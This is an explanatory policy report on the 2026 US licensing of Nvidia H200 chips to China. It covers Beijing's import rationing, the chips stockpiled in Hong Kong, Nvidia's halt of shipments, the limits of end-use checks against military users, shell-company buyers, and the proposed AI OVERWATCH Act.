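The first sizable deliveries became public on August 18, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Lenovo and other hardware makers had also resumed offering H200 servers to Chinese customers.

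By November 6, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Two of Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had still not approved large imports to the mainland. Nvidia announced its halt eleven days later.

### How Beijing rations the chips

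The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A Chinese company therefore needs case-by-case approval from two governments, and neither promises to approve a purchase that meets its stated conditions. The NDRC can admit more or fewer chips without changing any published rule, which may be why Chinese policy seemed to change direction several times in 2026.

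Beijing's main aim appears to be protecting orders for domestic chipmakers without letting its AI developers fall too far behind. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which suits those processors' strengths fairly well. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while pursuing self-sufficiency.

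Chinese officials also discussed making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. At one to one, for example, ByteDance would have had to order 10,000 Chinese chips along with its 10,000 H200s. But Chinese chipmakers could not meet existing demand, so this condition might have delayed H200 purchases more than it helped Huawei. It would make more sense once Huawei has chips to spare.

The government is planning for that time. In June, it drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centers, according to The Next Web. If companies could import H200s freely, they would probably spend some of that money on American chips.

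Beijing has also raised security concerns about American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. The Straits Times also lists cybersecurity among the concerns behind the limits on the H200. Outsiders cannot easily judge how seriously officials take this risk, but officials who thought Washington could spy through the H200 or shut it down would be unlikely to reserve it for training China's most important AI models. Security concerns would better explain a ban on using the chips in government systems than a quota for ByteDance.

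Chinese demand for AI chips is strong, so weak demand does not explain why so few have arrived. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is roughly $900,000, or more than $110,000 per chip including its share of the server. Nvidia was reportedly asking about $27,000 for the chip alone, so some buyers were evidently willing to pay several times the official price. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

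### Why Hong Kong?

In August, the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed H200s outside the mainland, and that regulators were letting them ship the chips to Hong Kong. The January rule covers only end users in China or Macau, but American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. An exporter can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s sent to a data center that Tencent runs in Hong Kong.

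BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong has its own customs border, so an H200 can be shipped to a warehouse there without entering the mainland for Chinese customs purposes. Hong Kong and Macau, which is also a separate customs territory, are the only places where a Chinese company can keep the chips off the mainland and still benefit from the January rule.

Exporters already needed a license to send H200s to Hong Kong before the BIS guidance of May 31, and the guidance did not stop BIS from granting one. The Next Web therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that the guidance closed a loophole that a Hong Kong data center would otherwise have opened.

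An individual license could still be narrower than the rule. Each license names an ultimate consignee, and BIS can add conditions on where that company uses the chips. The full licenses are not public, so it is unclear whether a buyer approved for a data center near Beijing may use its H200s in Hong Kong instead.

Moving chips from Hong Kong to the mainland matters more. If Alibaba installed licensed H200s in Hong Kong and moved them to Hangzhou a year later, the move would probably not count as an in-country transfer that needs a new license, because American rules treat both cities as part of China and Alibaba would still be the user. Unless the original license fixed the location, the Chinese government alone could decide when the chips moved to the mainland.

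In the meantime, companies can use only some of the chips in Hong Kong. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) puts the city's installed data center capacity at about 581 megawatts. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so one company's 75,000 chips could use 52.5 megawatts, or 9 percent of that capacity. All 600,000 chips reportedly stored there could use 420 megawatts, or 72 percent, not counting other server parts and cooling. Much of the city's capacity is presumably already in use. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that everyone "struggles to find a way to use them in Hong Kong".

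Engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over a network, and a company that trains its models there needs fewer chips on the mainland. This weakens the protection that the restriction gives Huawei, but Hong Kong's power shortage limits how much companies can train there. Nobody has shown that Beijing chose Hong Kong because of the shortage. The city is also a convenient place to store chips, since more than half of China's chip imports already pass through it.

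### What held Nvidia back?

Nvidia contributed to the early delay by resisting the Know Your Customer (KYC) conditions that officials proposed for its ByteDance license. Nvidia probably lost some weeks to the negotiations.

A lack of chips does not explain the shortfall. Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity to its newer Rubin chips in March, but it already had about 700,000 H200s in stock, more than BIS had approved by May. In August it still had about 500,000, made largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

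In July, Nvidia also cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, The Next Web reports. This could have made it harder for resellers to get chips, but it doesn't explain why Tencent, which had its own licenses, received only about 10,000 H200s.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products, including the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

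The timing suggests that politics in Washington contributed to Nvidia's decision to halt the sales. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them, resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that new American export rules came out the day before the halt, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk the same day it stopped selling. The committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company in Nvidia's position might well give up a small, controversial business.

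Beijing's restrictions could also explain the halt. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were already in Hong Kong with no permission to take them across the border, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. It may have stopped for both reasons.

Kress's statement leaves the future of the chips in Hong Kong unclear. Nvidia may still deliver them if Beijing lets them in, or it may try to sell them elsewhere, which in many cases would require further US permission. The halt does not cancel the licenses, so Nvidia could resume shipments. It also does not apply to AMD, which had approval to sell 300,000 chips. BIS had recorded no shipments of those chips by May 11, and the reports of deliveries in August and November cover only Nvidia's H200.

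### The effect on Nvidia's revenue

In the quarter that ended on October 25, Hopper products that went to China made up $2.4 billion, or a little over 2 percent, of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported.

Nvidia had left China out of its revenue forecasts long before shipments stopped. For the quarter that ended in April 2026, it forecast total revenue of $78.0 billion and assumed that none would come from data center computing products in China. It made the same assumption in August, when it forecast $108.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Revenue came to $115.8 billion, and the Chinese sales account for less than a third of the difference. The forecast for the following quarter, $130.0 billion, again excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Investors therefore learned little in November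 from the missing Chinese revenue in the forecast, but they did learn that shipments had stopped.

The unsold chips could matter more to Nvidia than the lost sales. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring in about $16 billion. But the H200 is a standard product with customers in many countries, so Nvidia is more likely to sell its stock than it was with the H20, which led to the $4.5 billion charge in 2025.

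Nvidia's results for the quarter ending in October show no sign of a similar loss on the H200. Nvidia announced the halt after that quarter had ended, however, so any resulting charge would appear in later results. A $4.5 billion charge would have cut the quarter's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold) by almost 4 percentage points, but the margin fell by only 0.2 points, from 75.0 to 74.8 percent.

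### How many chips have arrived?

The best figure for deliveries comes from Reuters, which reported on November 6 that "several" major companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If "several" means three to six, the total is 30,000 to 60,000. Reuters attributed the figure to one unnamed person, though the Financial Times had already reported deliveries of the same size to ByteDance and Tencent. The Reuters figure does not include the small quantities that its sources said had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

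Nvidia's revenue provides a rough upper limit on the number of H200s sold to China. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000. In the previous quarter, sales of H200s to China were less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or fewer than 36,000 chips. Nvidia had therefore sold China at most about 125,000 by October 25. The total would be lower if Nvidia charged more than $27,000 per chip or if the revenue included other equipment. Some of the chips were probably still in Hong Kong.

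These figures are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 unless Nvidia or its partners still owned most of it. A stockpile that size would also slightly exceed the number of H200s BIS had approved by May, and if Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all of it must have reached Hong Kong after mid-July. BIS approved more buyers after May, so the 600,000 figure is possible, but it is less certain than the smaller deliveries to the mainland.

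### Washington, Beijing or Nvidia?

The main obstacle changed over the year:

| Period in 2026 | American licenses for H200s | Chinese import permission | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January to late February | None | Refused, then granted for over 400,000 with conditions | None |
| Late February to May | Nearly 580,000 approved by May 11 | Mostly withheld | None |
| June to mid-July | More buyers approved | Limited purchases promised | "Very few" |
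| Mid-July to early November | Still valid | Small batches | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| Since November 17 | Still valid | No large imports known | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

Washington's slow start delayed the buyers but probably didn't much reduce the number of chips they could import, because BIS licenses usually last four years. A company that received its license in April could still have imported its full allowance by the end of the year if Beijing had agreed.

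Beijing is responsible for most of the shortfall. Even if it was willing to admit 200,000 H200s, the upper end of the total reported in July, it kept out about 380,000 of the nearly 580,000 that BIS had approved by May, or almost two-thirds. The other 140,000 to 170,000 missing chips might have been acceptable to Beijing but had not arrived by early November. Slow Chinese approvals probably explain most of that gap too, since Nvidia had the chips in stock and was still shipping them until at least late October.

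Since November 17, Nvidia's own decision has been enough to stop new shipments. Even if Beijing now approved large imports, buyers would still need to find out whether Nvidia would release the chips in Hong Kong.

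## Can the safeguards keep the chips from military users?

The safeguards can probably stop China's armed forces from buying H200s openly, but they can't reliably prevent military users from gaining access to the chips after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can investigate a buyer before it issues a license. After that, BIS relies on records the buyer keeps in China and on visits that need the Chinese government's cooperation.

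No military user is known to have obtained an H200 exported under the January rule. This is only mildly reassuring, because probably no more than 60,000 of the chips had reached the mainland by early November, and nearly all had been there for less than four months.

### What could an inspector find?

In the January rule, BIS promised to check parts of the certifications but did not commit to inspecting data centers. The certifications do not include the buyer's consent to an inspection, though BIS could make that consent a condition of a license.

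The US usually verifies how exported goods are used through an end-use check, in which an American official visits the recipient to confirm that the goods are there and that their use matches the license. In China, these visits follow terms set in a 2004 exchange of letters between the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce. BIS requests each visit through the ministry, which arranges it and can send its own officials along. The company therefore knows that inspectors are coming, and the Chinese government can delay a visit it does not want.

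BIS can penalize companies for such delays under a policy it adopted in October 2022, after a long period in which China had allowed hardly any checks. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. China began allowing visits again soon after BIS adopted the policy. But the threat of being listed matters less to a company that has already received all the American chips it expects to get.

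BIS also has few people to make the visits. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, including in Beijing and Hong Kong. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting on H200 buyers, a BIS spokesman told the newspaper that the agency had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Enforcement officers mostly work on cases inside the United States, so that figure is a poor guide to how many Chinese data centers BIS can inspect.

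If the cloud company in Shenzhen has 10,000 H200s, it keeps them in about 1,250 servers. A visiting inspector could count the servers and compare a sample of serial numbers with the exporter's list, so the company would find it hard to hide a thousand missing chips.

Suppose a military laboratory instead rents eight of those servers, or 64 chips, remotely. Every chip would still be in place, so an inspector walking through the building would see nothing unusual. To find the laboratory, the inspector would need the cloud company's customer records and would have to recognize the laboratory in them, though it might have opened its account under the name of an ordinary software company. The laboratory would be using 0.64 percent of the site's chips, so its share of the electricity or network traffic would not stand out either.

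Chinese law makes this harder still. A 2017 law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a 2021 law forbids them from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A cloud company that sincerely promises to keep out military users could still be unable to refuse a request from the state or show American officials who its customers are.

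### Does China's military want American chips?

Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". If he is right, the weaknesses in the safeguards hardly matter. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because a military that relied on H200s could lose its supply in a crisis and would have to worry about hidden flaws in the hardware.

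But Chinese military units have repeatedly tried to buy the chips. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* describes a study by the company Wirescreen of 3,800 Chinese procurement records on high-end chips and computing. The study found more than 500 instances in which military units sought Nvidia chips, by name or by technical specification. The units came from nearly every branch of the military, and their work included simulating nuclear explosions, carrying out cyberattacks and planning war games. The records don't prove that the units received the chips, but they are hard to reconcile with Rizzo's claim.

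Suppliers that serve both ordinary and military customers are also common. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, Nvidia names more than 120 Chinese companies as partners on its website, and since 2022 at least 23 of its Chinese partners have won bids to supply organizations that the US placed on the Entity List for their military ties. The partners' customers include subsidiaries of three of China's largest defense contractors, a unit of the People's Liberation Army, and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that work closely with the defense industry. Some buyers requested Nvidia chips in their tenders, but it is not clear from the records that every deal included Nvidia products.

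C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found purchases on a much smaller scale. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers and are less than a thousandth of the 75,000 that BIS approved for a typical large buyer. That may be enough for some military research. A single H200 can run a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, and a group that simulates weapons or adapts an existing model doesn't need a data center the size of Tencent's. The rule's volume cap limits how much computing power China as a whole can gain, but it does almost nothing about uses this small, so preventing them depends on the controls on individual users.

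### Why companies on the Pentagon's list can get licenses

The Pentagon lists Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies, yet all four have approval to buy chips under a rule that excludes military users. BIS could approve them because being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a sale. The January rule bars parties on BIS's Entity List and military end users as defined in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

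| | Entity List | Chinese military companies list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS and other departments | The Pentagon |
| Reason for listing | Activities contrary to US security or foreign policy | Ties to China's military, or contributions to its defense industry |
| Main legal effect | Suppliers need a license, which BIS usually refuses | The Pentagon may not buy from the company |
| Effect on an H200 application | Rules out case-by-case review | None automatically |

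Congress created the Pentagon's list in Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. Its main purpose is to warn American companies and investors and to keep listed companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with them.

The two tests for a military connection also differ. The Pentagon can list a company for contributing to "military-civil fusion", for example through research ties to certain government bodies. Under the EAR, a company outside the armed forces, police and intelligence services is a military end user only if its work is meant to support military uses, such as developing or maintaining military equipment. A large internet company could easily meet only the first test, but it could also meet both. A company's absence from the Entity List does not settle which is the case.

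BIS could have refused these companies anyway, because case-by-case review lets officials consider any risk. The Defense Department can also review license applications, so it could have objected to sales to companies on its own list. Whether it objected is not public.

The Pentagon added Tencent to its list in January 2025, more than a year before BIS approved any H200 sale. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD later. If it did so only after BIS had approved their purchases, BIS could not have relied on the listing for those three companies, although it could have looked at the same evidence.

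Chris McGuire, the former official, said the approvals call into question whether the Commerce Department "conducted any serious national security review", according to AsiaOne. His criticism is strongest for Tencent, which accounts for more than half of the chips BIS approved for the four companies.

In 2025, Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. Alibaba has also denied being a Chinese military company. None of the four companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about the approvals in November 2026.

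BIS could have barred every company on the Pentagon's list of firms it officially links to China's military. That would have been simple to apply and would have spared the government the embarrassment of approving sales to those firms, but it would also have excluded several of the biggest commercial buyers. It would not have fully prevented military use either, since a military laboratory could rent H200s from an unlisted cloud company. What a buyer does with its chips probably matters more than whether it is listed. Among the listed companies, BYD, which makes cars and has 4,000 approved chips, seems a smaller risk than a cloud company with 75,000 chips and thousands of outside customers.

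Many of the certifications rely on the buyer's word, so the buyer's honesty matters too. BIS had cleared ZTE to buy H200s by July 2026, according to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI* (Ferreira, 2026). ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. In 2018, BIS temporarily cut the company off from American suppliers after finding that it had made false statements to the agency about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE may have reformed since then, but its record makes it an odd customer to approve under a system that relies on self-reporting.

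### Approved companies with empty offices

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that reporters could not find New Matrix, a company BIS had approved earlier in the year to build H200s into AI servers. Its registered address was in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. The space was bare, with wires hanging from the ceiling in place of lights, and the building's directory did not list the company (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin*, the Turkish edition of the article).

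New Matrix was 17 months old, and two of its main owners appeared in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin, according to Times of AI. Wise Road is a Chinese private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

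The analysts infer that New Matrix is a front from two findings, the empty office and the names in the records. No government agency is known to have confirmed this. The empty office doesn't prove it, because a registered address in China can be a formality and a young company might do its work elsewhere. But a company that assembles AI servers needs a factory, or at least a contract with one, and BIS should have been able to find out where that factory was before granting a license.

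In September, the newspaper had reported a similar case involving Maginfra, another approved company with an apparently unused office. Analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, a large server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. The evidence for the link is shared patents and staff, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). The newspaper also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

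Such ties do not necessarily break the rule. The Entity List names particular companies, and a company with a different name and registration is legally a different party. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that extension for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, so the extension was not in force when BIS issued the approvals in the House records. Even in force, it might not have covered New Matrix, because sharing owners with a fund's affiliates is different from being owned by the fund. Similarly, the listing of Inspur, a Chinese company, does not cover its affiliate Aivres, which is a separate company in California.

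An assembler may also avoid some of the rule's conditions. The Know Your Customer (KYC) and physical security requirements apply only to the ultimate consignee, and New Matrix would be an intermediate party if it only builds servers for someone else. The ban on listed and military parties would still cover it, but BIS would not automatically receive a description of New Matrix's security, even though the company could handle thousands of chips.

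The House Foreign Affairs Committee made a related accusation when it released the licensing records, saying they included requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for sales to Chinese companies. The committee did not name the companies in its announcement or say whether BIS approved the requests. It called the fronts only "possible," so the accusation is a suspicion rather than a finding of smuggling.

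BIS told the New York Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Nvidia's Rizzo said that China strictly limits H200 imports to favor domestic chips. In the replies Times of AI reports, neither BIS nor Rizzo explains who is behind New Matrix or where it works.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she had "a ton of concerns" about whether the Commerce Department and Nvidia were doing enough to enforce the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips have empty*. The two empty offices justify her concern. Investigating a buyer before approval is the easiest part of enforcement, because BIS can refuse a license until it gets answers. If officials missed what reporters learned from a visit and public corporate records, they are unlikely to notice a military customer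 renting a few servers a year later.

### Are licensed chips easier to watch than smuggled ones?

Supporters of the sales can argue that the alternative to an imperfectly monitored H200 is often a smuggled one. For a licensed chip, BIS knows the buyer, how many chips were approved and, in most cases, the intended site. The buyer also has a reason to comply, because BIS can revoke its license or put it on the Entity List. A smuggled chip comes with no certifications, and its owner has already shown that it is willing to ignore American law.

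Smuggling is certainly a large problem, though Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is very uncertain. Documented cases cover only a tiny part of that total. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

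Prosecutions account for only a slightly larger share. On December 8, 2025, the day President Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The case involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of which never left the country. At the same price, that is about 5,300 chips, still under 1 percent of the estimated total.

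BIS says it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of export violations. AsiaOne reports that the controversy around Nvidia in November 2026 drew attention to unpunished smuggling cases.

Larger suspected cases have been slow to produce results. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to Chinese technology firms, was helping companies in China get around the controls. Singapore's police said they were investigating it for breaches of local law. Megaspeed may have done nothing wrong, but the case matters far more than a few dozen small shipments because it may involve billions of dollars' worth of chips.

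The defenders' argument works best if licensed chips replace smuggled ones, but so far there have been too few licensed chips to do that. The H200s delivered to the mainland by early November amount to less than a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. Some smugglers also deal in Blackwell chips, which the January rule does not make easier to buy legally.

Legal sales could make illegal ones harder to spot. Under the old policy, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence that someone had broken American export law. Now an investigator has to find out whether the chip was exported under a license, which requires its serial number and a reliable record of where licensed chips are supposed to be.

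The shortage on the mainland also gives licensed buyers a reason to resell. At October's prices, a buyer could make several hundred thousand dollars on each eight-chip server, even after paying for the rest of the machine. Flanagan and colleagues note that such a resale would face a presumption of denial, but the presumption deters a company only if it thinks BIS might find out. Alibaba or Tencent would risk far too much for this profit, but a little-known company with an empty office has less to lose.

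Licensing would look like the safer arrangement, as its defenders argue, if BIS could regularly account for nearly all licensed chips and if black market prices in China fell as legal deliveries grew. Beijing has admitted so few chips that this argument has not had a fair test.

### Nvidia's compliance measures of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced measures that go beyond what the January rule requires. The most concrete is that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

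Location records would help with the easier half of the inspector's task, checking for missing chips, because BIS would not have to count servers by hand. They would not identify a military laboratory that rents chips over the network. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026), an Al Jazeera report, describes the tool as verifying the identity and location of users, but Nvidia's announcement mentions only the identity and location of its products.

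Fleet Intelligence also covers only a small share of chips so far. It monitors just over 100,000 data center chips, whereas Nvidia had sold an estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s alone by the end of 2025. The new requirement may not apply to the H200s that Alibaba and Tencent bought under license, because the term "neocloud" does not usually include those companies. The requirement seems better suited to Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion takes place. Congress is considering whether to make location tracking mandatory.

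Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers after delivery to confirm that chips are where they should be. It may get into Chinese data centers more easily than American officials, since customers want its technical support. But it would be checking on companies that it hopes will buy more chips, and it could lose both the customer and the license if it found a problem. Its visits would be more convincing if BIS received the results and repeated some of the visits itself.

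The company is also applying BIS's November rule on remote access worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. The rule could leave Chinese companies, and any military customers they serve, with less access to chips more powerful than the H200.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that Nvidia's compliance program is a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for the program. Nvidia's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he resigned over a personal scandal, and he was due to face congressional investigators the next day.

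Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, responsible for export controls across the company, and was considering outside candidates when it announced the position. The officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, which could make it easier to turn down a profitable sale when the company cannot locate the customer.

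## How could Congress tighten or replace the rule?

Congress could override much of the January rule through the annual defense bill. As of December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three export control bills to it but had not released a final text. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and require that Congress get 30 days' notice before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses sales of weaker chips such as the H200. BIS can also change the rule at any time without Congress.

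### How BIS could change the rule without Congress

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and then usually wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts BIS from this procedure when it writes export controls. BIS posted the rule on January 13 without asking for comments, and it took effect on January 15.

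BIS could undo the rule just as quickly. If it lowered the limit on total processing performance (TPP) from 21,000 to 15,000, the H200 and the MI325X would both face a presumption of denial again. If it raised the limits to a TPP of 37,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,500 GB/s, Nvidia's B200 would fall below both.

BIS can tighten the policy without a new rule by refusing applications, revoking licenses, or sending a company a letter that imposes a license requirement, as the government did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

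A statute can bind later administrations as well as the current one, because it lasts until Congress passes another law. It would also spare companies a reversal like the one over the H20 in 2025. But performance limits go out of date. If a chipmaker found a gap in a statute, as Nvidia did in the 2022 rule with the A800, it could keep using the gap until Congress acted, unless the statute let BIS close it.

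### Which chips would the AI OVERWATCH Act ban?

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on April 30, would create two categories of chips. BIS could license "covered" chips for China after notifying Congress, but would have to refuse every license for "restricted" ones. A chip falls into a category if it meets any one of the conditions in that category's column.

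| | Covered | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP and performance density together | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 | 1,600 and 21 |
| Bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 to memory, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 combined | No limit |
| Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Same limits | TPP of 4,800, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 |

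The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is restricted. The H200 and the MI325X are covered but not restricted, because both have a TPP below 21,000 and were on sale before 2026. The H200's processor has an area of 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 19.5, just under the limit of 21. The senators evidently chose the limits to leave the H200 out of the ban.

The bill is much stricter about new designs. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would be restricted, even though BIS could still license the H200, which is three times as fast. Half a B200 would also be restricted, although it would pass the January rule's two performance limits. But Nvidia could still seek licenses for a new chip like the H20, with a TPP below 2,400, low density and fast memory, because the restricted category has no memory limit.

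The bill does not mention Blackwell. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, the Blackwell card that meets the January limits, was on sale before 2026 and has a density of only about 11, so the ban would not cover it. The bill also excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. If the RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered count as workstation products, the bill would not cover them, wherever the buyers install them.

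### How long would the ban last?

The April text sets no end date for the ban, but it would let BIS change the performance limits starting 24 months after the Commerce Department gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. To make a change, BIS would need a majority vote of an interagency committee and would have to consult Congress at least 30 days in advance.

By July, senators had cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The "two years" is presumably that 24-month wait, in which case the ban might continue after 18 months until BIS decided to loosen it.

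*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, suggests a weaker measure. It describes the July version as extending President Trump's existing policy "for 18 months". If the ban expired after 18 months and Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, BIS could license Blackwell chips again from June 2028. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the ban would never bind another president, although the bill's other requirements could.

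### What would happen to H200 and MI325X licenses?

The April text would terminate, on the day the bill became law, every license for covered chips going to companies that are located in China or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. That includes every approval in the records the House committee released. Companies could keep the chips they had already received, but Nvidia and its partners would need new licenses to hand over any H200s they still own in Hong Kong.

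Until two weeks after Congress received the strategy, BIS would have to refuse each license application within one business day. The strategy would have to include the Commerce Department's assessment of, among other things, whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the main point in dispute between supporters and critics of the sales. The April text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely control how long the freeze lasted.

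After that, BIS could again approve exports of H200s and MI325Xs, but it would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days beforehand. The wait would be 60 days for applications it sent between July 10 and September 7, because Congress is usually in recess for part of that period.

The certifications would be a bigger obstacle than the wait. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It could hardly certify this for the four approved buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not hurt the American lead in total computing power. A strict reading of that requirement could rule out any sizable shipment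 to China.

The July version seems much less restrictive of sales. According to Banks's office, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access. Exporters already make similar promises under the January rule, but the July version would require the government to certify them.

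| | January rule | April Senate bill | July version, as Banks's office summarizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Presumption of denial | Ban with no end date | Ban for 18 months |
| New H200 and MI325X applications | Case by case | Refusal until the strategy arrives, then certifications and notice | License possible after certifications |
| Existing licenses | Valid | Terminated | Not mentioned |

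Banks's office says the July version would write the administration's H200 rule into law. Terminating every license granted under that rule would be hard to reconcile with that description, so existing licenses probably have a better chance of surviving than they did in April, though the final wording will determine whether they do.

### Could Congress really block a license?

The House version of the bill would let Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

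The history of arms sales suggests that Congress would struggle to block a license. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and the president's own administration would have proposed the license. In 2019, Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

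The Senate's April text requires notice but has no disapproval procedure. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale, though it could rarely do so within 30 days. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says the version that leaders agreed on in December gives Congress 30 days to block licenses, which suggests that the House approach may have prevailed.

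Advance notice could change decisions even without a vote. The House committee published the details of the 2026 approvals six months after BIS had made most or all of them. If staff had received New Matrix's name a month before BIS approved the company, they could have asked where its factory was.

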